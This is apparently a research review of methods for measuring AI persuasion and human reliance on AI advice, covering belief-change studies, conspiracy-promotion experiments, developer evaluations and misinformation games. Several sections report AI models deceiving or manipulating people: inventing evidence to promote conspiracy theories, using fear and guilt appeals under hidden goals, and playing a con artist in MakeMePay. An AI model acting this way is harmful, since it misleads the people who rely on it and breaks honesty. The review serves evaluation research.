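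Measuring belief changes again later can also show whether influence lasts. Five to ten months after a single conversation, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lasting effect was small, though repeated conversations might have a larger one.

Many political questions have no established correct answer. But political opinions usually rest partly on factual beliefs, such as how much money a tax raises, and researchers can score those for accuracy.

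Covert influence can also wrong people even when it leaves them with true beliefs. If a chatbot invents a local outbreak to frighten someone into getting a vaccine that would be good for her, it has deceived her, although a score based on her final belief would record an improvement. Counting belief changes wouldn't reveal the deception either, so researchers also have to examine what the model said. Akbulut and colleagues did so by counting manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in a model's replies about public policy. These tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers told the model to use them, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions were about equally successful at changing people's policy views. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less belief change, though they may not have caused the difference.

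### Accurate claims and accurate beliefs

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 factual claims that the models made. A model with web search rated each claim for accuracy from 0 to 100, and in a sample its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did. The table shows how several changes affected persuasion and the share of accurate claims, in percentage points.

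| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade best (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on successful persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 | +4.9 |
| Telling Llama-3.1-405B to use made-up information | −0.7 | −2.5 |

The first two changes made models more persuasive and less accurate. In the last two rows, the effect on persuasion was small enough to be due to chance. The most persuasive of eight prompts was an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence. With this prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts.

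The last row is not evidence that falsehoods persuade better than facts. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain made the same point about this study and a study of voters published at the same time. The researchers' explanation is that models persuade by making many claims, and become less accurate when they try to make more. Their 2026 study fits this explanation. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that people could barely tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had a correlation of 0.05 with the feeling that the other party had lied or made things up.

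These accuracy figures describe what the AI said, not whether people ended up with more accurate beliefs. The researchers estimated that an AI using the most persuasive combination of methods would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. Multiplying these averages gives about 7 false claims instead of 1, but also about 16 true claims instead of 5. Whether someone who talked to the more persuasive AI would finish better informed depends on which claims they believed, what they already knew and how much each claim mattered.

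*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) has the same limit. Before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, the researchers had a model argue for one of two leading candidates. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the American part involved 2,306 people, and that the model moved its candidate's opponents more than it strengthened supporters' views. The researchers had told the model to stick to facts, but in all three countries it made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-wing candidates. This is good evidence of a difference in what the model told voters, but the study again measured the accuracy of the AI's claims, and a preference for a candidate can't be scored as correct or incorrect.

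Argyle describes "an extensive threat of misinformation" in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on both studies. "Threat" is a fair word, since people heard many false claims and the later study suggests they would struggle to recognise them. But neither study measured how much misinformation people came to believe.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), another British study, measured whether people's beliefs became more accurate. In randomised trials, 2,858 people researched political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and the researchers recorded their belief in true and false statements before and after. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell, by about the same amount in both groups. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that this held for all four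 political issues, even when the researchers prompted the chatbots to be more persuasive.

This is reassuring, but inaccurate claims are still a concern. People who look something up choose their own questions, whereas the model in a persuasion experiment is set up to change people's minds. A test of chosen statements would also miss false beliefs about anything those statements didn't cover. To measure how persuasion affects knowledge, researchers could add a factual test to a persuasion experiment and include the false claims the model made.

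### Persuaders who tell the truth and persuaders who lie

A quiz can measure persuasion and accuracy with the same answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people answer ten two-option questions involving trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on the rest. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the promoted answer.

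Quiz takers went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with human persuaders 59.9% of the time. Claude was the better persuader, but these rates don't show whether anyone benefited. The next table shows how often quiz takers were right. A later experiment with DeepSeek v3 used some different questions, so its control group had a different score.

| Persuader | Working alone | Persuader argues for the right answer | Persuader argues for the wrong answer |
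|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Claude raised people's accuracy more than human persuaders did when it argued for the right answer (by 12.2 points), and lowered it more when it argued for a wrong one (by 15.1 points). If they argued for the right answer half the time, human persuaders would leave accuracy unchanged, while Claude would lower it by about 1.5 points. To raise accuracy, Claude would have to argue for the right answer more than 55% of the time (15.1/(12.2 + 15.1)), and DeepSeek more than 68%.

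Claude had a clearly larger effect when it told the truth than when it lied, as a share of the answers it could change, although these figures might suggest that people are easier to mislead than to correct. People working alone got 30% of their answers wrong and 70% right. Claude reduced the wrong answers by 41% when it told the truth and the right answers by 22% when it lied. These are net changes, because some people may have moved away from Claude's answer.

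The direction of the effects isn't in doubt, but their exact sizes are less certain. When a question has two options, following a truthful persuader means giving the right answer, so the two rates should match. But people followed a truthful Claude 88.6% of the time and were right 82.4% of the time. The forecasting questions might explain the gap if their right answers were unknown when the researchers assigned the sides.

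People also became harder to mislead as the quiz went on. Compliance with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while compliance with its right answers did not reliably decline. A researcher who counted only overall compliance would have seen Claude losing influence, but not that people were mainly learning to resist its mistakes.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories and into them

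Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. That finding shows that an AI can improve people's beliefs, but not whether the same method can worsen them as effectively. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested both directions in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory.

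In the first of four experiments, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with almost all of its safeguards removed. Average belief in the theory started at about 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The difference in size between the rise and the fall could easily be due to chance. An unmodified GPT-4o produced similar results, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9.

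The finding that both kinds of persuasion work about equally well assumes that people's ratings don't drift by themselves. The experiment had no control group, because earlier studies had found almost no change in people who talked to the AI about something else. Omitting one is reasonable for showing that both kinds of persuasion work, but riskier for showing that they work equally well, because any shared drift adds to one effect and subtracts from the other. If ratings had fallen by 2 points anyway, the real effects in the first experiment would have been 15.6 points up and 10.1 down.

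Belief changes of equal size can affect accuracy by different amounts. The researchers fact-checked the theories and found that 91% were false. If we treat the ratings as probabilities, someone who starts at 55% on a false theory improves their Brier score by 0.12 by moving down 12.1 points, but worsens it by 0.17 by moving up 13.6. The averages also don't show that large changes were more common among people who heard arguments against their theory. In that group, 16% moved at least 40 points in the model's direction, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for their theory. Large changes were therefore more likely to be improvements.

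#### Misleading people with true statements

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. When it promoted a theory, the share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the average increase in belief shrank from 11.9 points to about 4.6. Arguing against theories still worked about as well as before. Part of the improvement came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't promote the theory as instructed and often ended up arguing against it. But even when it did promote the theory, it was only 64% as effective as it was without the accuracy instruction.

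Belief in mostly false theories still rose, even though very few of the model's claims were clearly false. This is the best evidence here that accurate claims don't guarantee accurate beliefs. A model can mention a real government cover-up and leave out the reasons to think the theory being discussed is different. Unlike the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, these participants didn't know how the model had selected its facts.

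In the fourth experiment, the researchers compared four newer models and this time allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when they told the models to promote a theory.

| Model | Promoted the theory as told | Clearly false claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
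| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Of the three models that usually followed instructions, Claude made the smallest share of false claims but produced the largest average rise in belief, though the difference in belief between Claude and Grok could be due to chance. Ranking these models by the accuracy of their claims would therefore have been a poor guide to how much they damaged people's beliefs. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory, so its result reflects a refusal to mislead people rather than an inability to do so.

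Willingness to post about a theory followed a different pattern from belief. Participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After the models argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude and Grok promoted a theory, that share rose by only 8.8 and 8.5 points, and neither rise was statistically reliable. People may be more careful about what they post than about what they privately find plausible, so measuring belief change could overstate how far a conspiracy theory would spread.

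The harm was also reversible, at least at first. In the first experiment, people who had heard the case for a theory then talked to a model that corrected the false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its original level. That is an improvement, but the drop alone can't show that people recognised the better argument, because belief would also have fallen if they had simply followed whichever chatbot they talked to last.

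### What developers and public bodies measure

OpenAI originally listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through rules for its models' behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna, a policy researcher, suggested that the company might now see persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue (Fortune, 2025).

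Before that change, OpenAI had tested its models with posts from r/ChangeMyView, where people invite others to argue against their opinions. TechCrunch's *OpenAI used this subreddit to test AI persuasion* reports that the company disclosed the test when it released o3-mini. According to My First Paycheck's *OpenAI Tests AI Persuasion Skills on Reddit's ChangeMyView Forum*, the models wrote replies to users' posts in a controlled setting, and human testers evaluated the arguments. This measures how persuasive an argument seems to a tester, not whether the person who wrote the post changed their mind or whether a change would have been an improvement.

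Two other OpenAI tests use language models as targets. In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist and tries to get a donation from another model. In MakeMeSay, it tries to get another model to say a secret word without noticing the attempt. Neither test needs an accuracy measure, because the tested model succeeds by getting the money or the word.

Google DeepMind's evaluation, by Akbulut and colleagues, measured people's actions as well as their beliefs. It asked participants whether they would sign a petition, consult an adviser, or give up part of a bonus. Compared with the cards, the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, so results on one subject may not predict results on another. The study contributed to the company's published safety results for Gemini 3 Pro.

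AISI has studied both persuasion and knowledge. In *How do AI models persuade?*, AISI writes that the 2025 persuasion study aimed to understand what makes conversational AI persuasive. That study and its 2026 successor checked the AI's claims, while the trials comparing chatbots with search engines scored people's beliefs.

| Evaluation | What it measures | What it scores for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
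| OpenAI, r/ChangeMyView | Testers' opinions of arguments | Nothing |
| OpenAI, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay | What a simulated target does | Nothing |
| Google DeepMind, harmful manipulation | Belief change, actions and manipulative tactics | Nothing |
| AISI and partners, persuasion | Belief change and, in 2026, donations | The AI's claims |
| AISI, political knowledge | Belief in true and false statements | People's beliefs |

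DeepMind uses changes in belief and behaviour as a stand-in for harmful outcomes, but its figures are better evidence that the model can influence people than of how much harm that influence would do.

### Do tests of persuasion agree?

If researchers only want to measure a model's capability, different tests of persuasion should rank models in roughly the same order. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) checked this by running nine published automated tests on the same 15 models. The tests included MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, as well as tests in which models argue for an opinion, rewrite a text or defend a false claim. Seven models came first on at least one test.

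Eight of the tests gave consistent results when the researchers split each test's questions in half, but the average rank correlation between those eight was only 0.25. Most tests ranked the smallest models near the bottom, but among the five models that the researchers accessed through companies' servers, which included the most capable ones, the average correlation was 0.00. A regulator trying to identify the most persuasive leading model would get a different answer from almost every test.

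Part of the disagreement comes from refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of honest persuasion, but in the bottom two on the three reliable tests of manipulation. It refused every game of MakeMeSay. The researchers had scored refusals as zero, and excluding them raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34.

Some models refuse less openly. In the test that asks for a paragraph supporting a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the claim, it convinced the target 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the typical model. That could overstate its ability if it mostly agreed to defend the more plausible falsehoods. Still, its low overall score is no evidence that it would manipulate people poorly without its safeguards. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately from success,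 which would also have distinguished GPT-5.2's refusals from its failed attempts in the conspiracy experiment.

All of these comparisons use language models or software in place of people, and ordinary language models may be poor substitutes. Moore and colleagues had a model rate how human a target's responses and belief changes looked, on a scale from 0 to 100. Real people scored 80 on average, and a plainly prompted model scored about 65. A simulated person that kept an explicit record of its beliefs scored 81, though a language model's rating is limited evidence that the simulation thinks like a person. The choice of simulated target also changed the ranking of the persuaders. The weak agreement therefore doesn't show that experiments with people would disagree as much, but it is a good reason not to treat any one automated score as a general measure of persuasiveness.

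### Which conclusions need a score

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A model can change opinions, or does so better than people | Movement compared with a suitable control group |
| The influence lasts, or reaches many kinds of people | The same comparison months later, or in each group |
| A model is not persuasive | Little movement, and proof that the model tried |
| A model manipulated people | A record of the methods it used |
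| A model left people misinformed | People's beliefs, scored before and after |
| A model left people better informed | The same scores, compared with what people would otherwise have read |

A warning can make people harder to persuade without making their beliefs more accurate. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants saw a warning before talking to a model that tried to change their views. If warned participants change their views less, the warning has made them harder to persuade. To show that it also protects their knowledge, researchers would have to give the same warning before conversations with truthful and deceptive models. A warning that made people ignore both would reduce the harm from a model promoting conspiracy theories, but also the benefit from one correcting them.

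## Measuring whether people revise well after AI advice

In persuasion experiments, the AI argues for an assigned side. More often, people ask an AI for advice, for example on whether a scan shows a tumour, and then decide for themselves. To study this, researchers have a person answer a question, show them the AI's answer, and ask the question again.

### Switch rate and weight on advice

For questions with fixed options, researchers often report the switch rate, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. Unlike the change rate, it leaves out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

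The switch rate, like the change rate, doesn't show whether the changes were improvements. Suppose Ana and Ben each disagree with an AI on 40 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on half of them. Both have a switch rate of 50%, but Ana switches on 16 questions where the AI is right and 4 where it is wrong, while Ben does the reverse.

For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight on advice:

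weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who guesses that a parcel weighs 10 kg, hears 20 kg from the AI and settles on 15 kg gives the advice a weight of 0.5. If the parcel weighs 18 kg, the error falls from 8 kg to 3 kg. If it weighs 11 kg, the error rises from 1 kg to 4 kg.

The best weight to give the AI's advice depends on how accurate the person and the AI usually are. Suppose the person's typical error is 10 kg and the AI's is 5 kg, neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. The best weight is then 10²/(10² + 5²) = 0.8. A weight of 0.5 would be too low for this person but right for someone as accurate as the AI.

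### Appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates. "Relative AI reliance" is how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and they are wrong. "Relative self-reliance" is how often they keep their own answer when they are right and the AI is wrong. Ana scores 80% on both and Ben scores 20% on both. Both rates exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed at first, because the person may have kept their answer without relying on the AI.

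Neither rate means much alone. Someone who switches in a random 30% of disagreements will have a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 70%. The two rates add up to about 100% for anyone who switches without regard to whether the advice is good, so only a total above 100% is a sign that someone can tell good advice from bad.

Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone saw the AI's verdict, and about half also saw an explanation that highlighted the words behind the verdict. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its verdicts were wrong.

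| | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.59% | 38.87% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.87% | 69.45% |
| Change in accuracy after advice (points) | −1.56 | +2.45 |

The researchers took the 71.87% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the same group rejected right advice 70% of the time, so they were mostly ignoring the AI. With explanations, the rates of rejecting wrong advice and accepting right advice add up to 108%, which suggests some discernment, since they would add up to 100% if people couldn't tell right advice from wrong. The accuracy figures support this, because half of the AI's advice was wrong and following it more often would not have raised accuracy. The difference between the two groups' changes in accuracy was probably not due to chance (p = 0.02), although people did not do significantly better with the AI than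 alone.

An accuracy gain is weaker evidence of discernment when the advice is usually right. If the AI had been right 86% of the time, and its mistakes had been unrelated to people's own, the verdict-only group's accuracy would have risen by about 9 points at the same two rates. The group would have seemed to use advice well, although its members could hardly tell right advice from wrong.

Asking for a first answer may change how people treat advice. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that people became anchored to their first answers, which could explain why they switched so rarely. As one alternative, they propose predicting each first answer from data on people who did the task without AI.

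Inconsistent terminology is another difficulty. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, lists three labels for switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one: "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance".

### Following the AI too often or in the wrong cases

Schemmer's two rates are based on the outcome of each decision, so following usually reliable advice counts as over-reliance whenever that particular advice is wrong.

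*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker. This decision-maker sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and chooses the likelier one. People can fall short of this ideal by following the AI too often or too rarely, which causes "reliance loss", or by following it in the wrong cases, which causes "discrimination loss".

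Suppose a doctor disagrees with an AI about 100 scans, each of which either shows a tumour or doesn't. The AI is right on 80% of the 50 clear scans and 30% of the 50 blurred ones. The doctor would get 55 scans right by always following the AI and 45 by never following it.

| Decision-maker | Clear scans on which they follow the AI | Blurred scans on which they follow the AI | Expected right answers |
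|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 50 | 0 | 75 |
| Carla | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| David | 50 | 40 | 59 |

Carla follows the AI exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker does, but she chooses which scans to follow it on at random, so all 25 right answers she misses are discrimination loss. David follows it far too often, on 90 scans, but his 59 right answers are the most anyone could expect at that rate, so the 16 he misses are all reliance loss. Carla would look perfect and David careless if they were judged by switch rate alone, even though David gets more scans right. To improve, David should follow the AI less often, and Carla needs to learn which scans it handles badly.

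To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the ideal decision-maker's advantage over always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better. Here that advantage is 20 right answers.

Guo and colleagues then reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission test questions with an AI's help. Explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Another experiment, on hotel reviews, had little chance of showing people and AI doing better together than the AI alone, because the AI was so much better than people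 that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers.

The main calculation exaggerates how much people could have achieved, because its ideal decision-maker learns from the same data used to score the decisions. With enough detail about each case, this decision-maker in effect knows the answers. Guo and colleagues also used a more cautious method that grouped similar cases, and it supported the same conclusions.

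Recent studies of AI explanations also need to distinguish changing an answer from improving it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But their effect on how often people followed the AI did not reliably differ between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that people became better at telling the two apart. If the AI was usually right, people could have scored higher just by following it more. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clearer trade-off. Explanations with examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only highlighted features, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

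### Doctors who revise their diagnoses

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, on difficult written cases. They randomly assigned some of the doctors to work without AI. The others gave their diagnoses, saw a suggestion from GPT-5, and could then revise. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three.

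| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 37.2% |
| Doctors with AI, before the suggestion | 25.4% |
| Doctors with AI, after the suggestion | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 77.1% |

Doctors revised 47.4% of their answers after seeing the suggestion, which is 127 of about 268 answers, judging by the published percentages. They corrected 85 wrong answers after a right suggestion and changed one right answer to a wrong one after a wrong suggestion. The other 40 or so revisions did not change whether the correct diagnosis was on the list.

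Accuracy rose by 32 points in the AI group, but that group finished only 20 points ahead of the doctors without AI. The two figures differ because the AI group's first answers were 12 points less accurate than the other group's. Doctors in the AI group may have put less effort into answers they expected to revise, or the groups may have differed by chance. Either way, 20 points is the better estimate of how much the AI improved accuracy.

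The doctors corrected 85 of the 178 wrong answers for which GPT-5 had the right diagnosis, a relative AI reliance of 48%. They changed only 1 of their 69 right answers to a wrong one. That figure may overstate how well they resisted bad advice, because the 69 appear to include every answer that was right at first, even where GPT-5 agreed. On these cases, the doctors would have done better to follow GPT-5 every time. Bentegeac and colleagues caution that written cases are much tidier than real clinical records, so this result isn't an argument for replacing doctors.

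In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain and answered four questions before and after advice from GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among doctors shown a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those shown a Black female patient. The researchers randomised which patient each doctor saw, but all of them received AI advice, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the questions again. The doctors must have corrected at least 17–18% of their answers, but the net gain doesn't measure how many right answers they abandoned.

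Goh and colleagues conclude that doctors are willing to change their decisions. Whether that willingness is good depends on the advice. On the first question, 62% of doctors initially chose an urgent stress test, but the right answer was to send the patient to the emergency department. GPT-4 gave the right answer during the study, but when the researchers repeated the prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test. If doctors had been just as willing to follow that advice, those who chose the stress test would have stayed wrong, and some who were right might have switched.

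*Augmentation or erosion?* describes another trial, which compared doctors who had GPT-4 and their usual resources with doctors who had only the usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little. They may have prompted the model badly or dismissed its correct suggestions. Recording their answers before and after each suggestion would help distinguish these explanations.

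### An adviser that is always right

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to rate 12 factual claims and 12 opinions from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI response. A "belief switch" means that a person's rating crosses the midpoint, and a "belief shift" is the number of points it moves towards the AI's position. Neither measure accounts for correctness.

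The AI was always right about the factual claims, although participants didn't know this, so every switch towards it was an improvement. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. For the opinions, the AI supported people's views half the time and opposed them half the time, and agreement with it rose from 50.0% to 65.2%. People had initially disagreed with the AI on a smaller share of the facts than of the opinions, so these similar net increases resolved about 45% of disagreements about facts and 30% of those about opinions.

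Accuracy rose, but that isn't evidence that people judged the advice well, because someone who believed all of it would have scored 100%. Relative self-reliance can't be calculated, since the AI never gave wrong advice about a fact. Wu and colleagues excluded ten people who scored below 50% on the facts, which probably raised the final accuracy slightly.

Their main finding is that people switched more often after detailed responses than after brief ones, and more often after a neutral tone than after a hesitant one. Very confident language did not reliably increase switching, although it moved people further towards the AI's position. These findings are about influence, and a detailed, neutral response might also make a wrong answer more convincing. The researchers warn that people could misuse such techniques.

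Participants misread which side the AI was on in 9.8% of cases. Beliefs moved away from the AI's actual position in 19.3% of cases, but away from the position participants thought it held in only 12.2%, so some of the apparent resistance to the AI was confusion about its position.

### Distrust that looks like discernment

Misinformation researchers had already faced this problem when testing ways to make people less gullible. Many studies showed people false headlines and counted a drop in belief as a success. *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that the same drop would occur if people stopped believing news in general.

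Guay and colleagues recommend showing people true headlines as well as false ones and measuring discernment, the average rating of true headlines minus the average rating of false ones. If an intervention lowers belief in false headlines from 40 to 30 and belief in true ones from 70 to 60, discernment stays at 30. The intervention could even do harm, because people see far more true news than false. They also recommend reporting the two averages separately, since the same change in discernment can come from more belief in true news or less belief in false news.

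A well-known example is *Bad News*, a free online game that more than a million people have played. Players spread misinformation to learn how it works, which is meant to "inoculate" them against it. *Good News about Bad News*, a randomised study, reported that the game lowered the perceived reliability of false headlines by a substantial 0.60 standard deviations.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, rescored five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. They separated discrimination, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, from response bias, a general tendency to call headlines true or false. For each point on the rating scale, they calculated the share of true headlines and the share of false ones that people rated at least that high. Plotting one share against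 the other gives a curve, and the area under it measures discrimination. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an area of 1 means every true headline was rated above every false one.

This method can give a different result from a simple difference between averages. Suppose someone rates all true headlines 6 out of 7 and all false ones 2, then becomes more suspicious and rates the true ones 4 and the false ones 1. The difference between the averages falls from 4 to 3, but the person still separates true from false perfectly.

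When the true and false headlines were comparable, the games did not improve discrimination between them, but made players more likely to call any headline false. For the study that had reported the 0.60 effect, *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) lists a gain in discrimination of only 0.09 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, and a clear shift of 0.47 towards distrust.

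Two studies of the game *Bad News* seemed to show that it improved discrimination between true and false headlines. In the first evaluation, the true headlines were so widely known that people already rated them near the top of the scale, which made the comparison unreliable. In the other, 1,002 people in India improved by 0.45 standard deviations, but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. They found no reliable change in discrimination or in distrust. Each test contained only two true headlines, and the study was too small to rule out a slight benefit.

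One possible reply from supporters of such games is that lowering belief in false news can be a legitimate goal whatever happens to belief in true news. Guay and colleagues accept this goal if researchers state it in advance. General distrust could be useful where most of what people read is false, just as a model that resists every objection does well when most objections are wrong. But general distrust is a poor goal for ordinary news.

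The other reply is to improve the games. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, added exercises that gave players feedback. According to Seabrooke and colleagues' summary of an experiment with 2,558 people, players who did the exercises improved their discrimination by 0.06 standard deviations, while those who only played did not reliably improve. The exercises also roughly halved the shift towards distrust, from 0.35 to 0.16. In another of Leder's experiments, with 882 people, discrimination improved by 0.19 and people became slightly more willing to believe headlines. These gains are small, but unlike the original result, they can't be explained by distrust alone.
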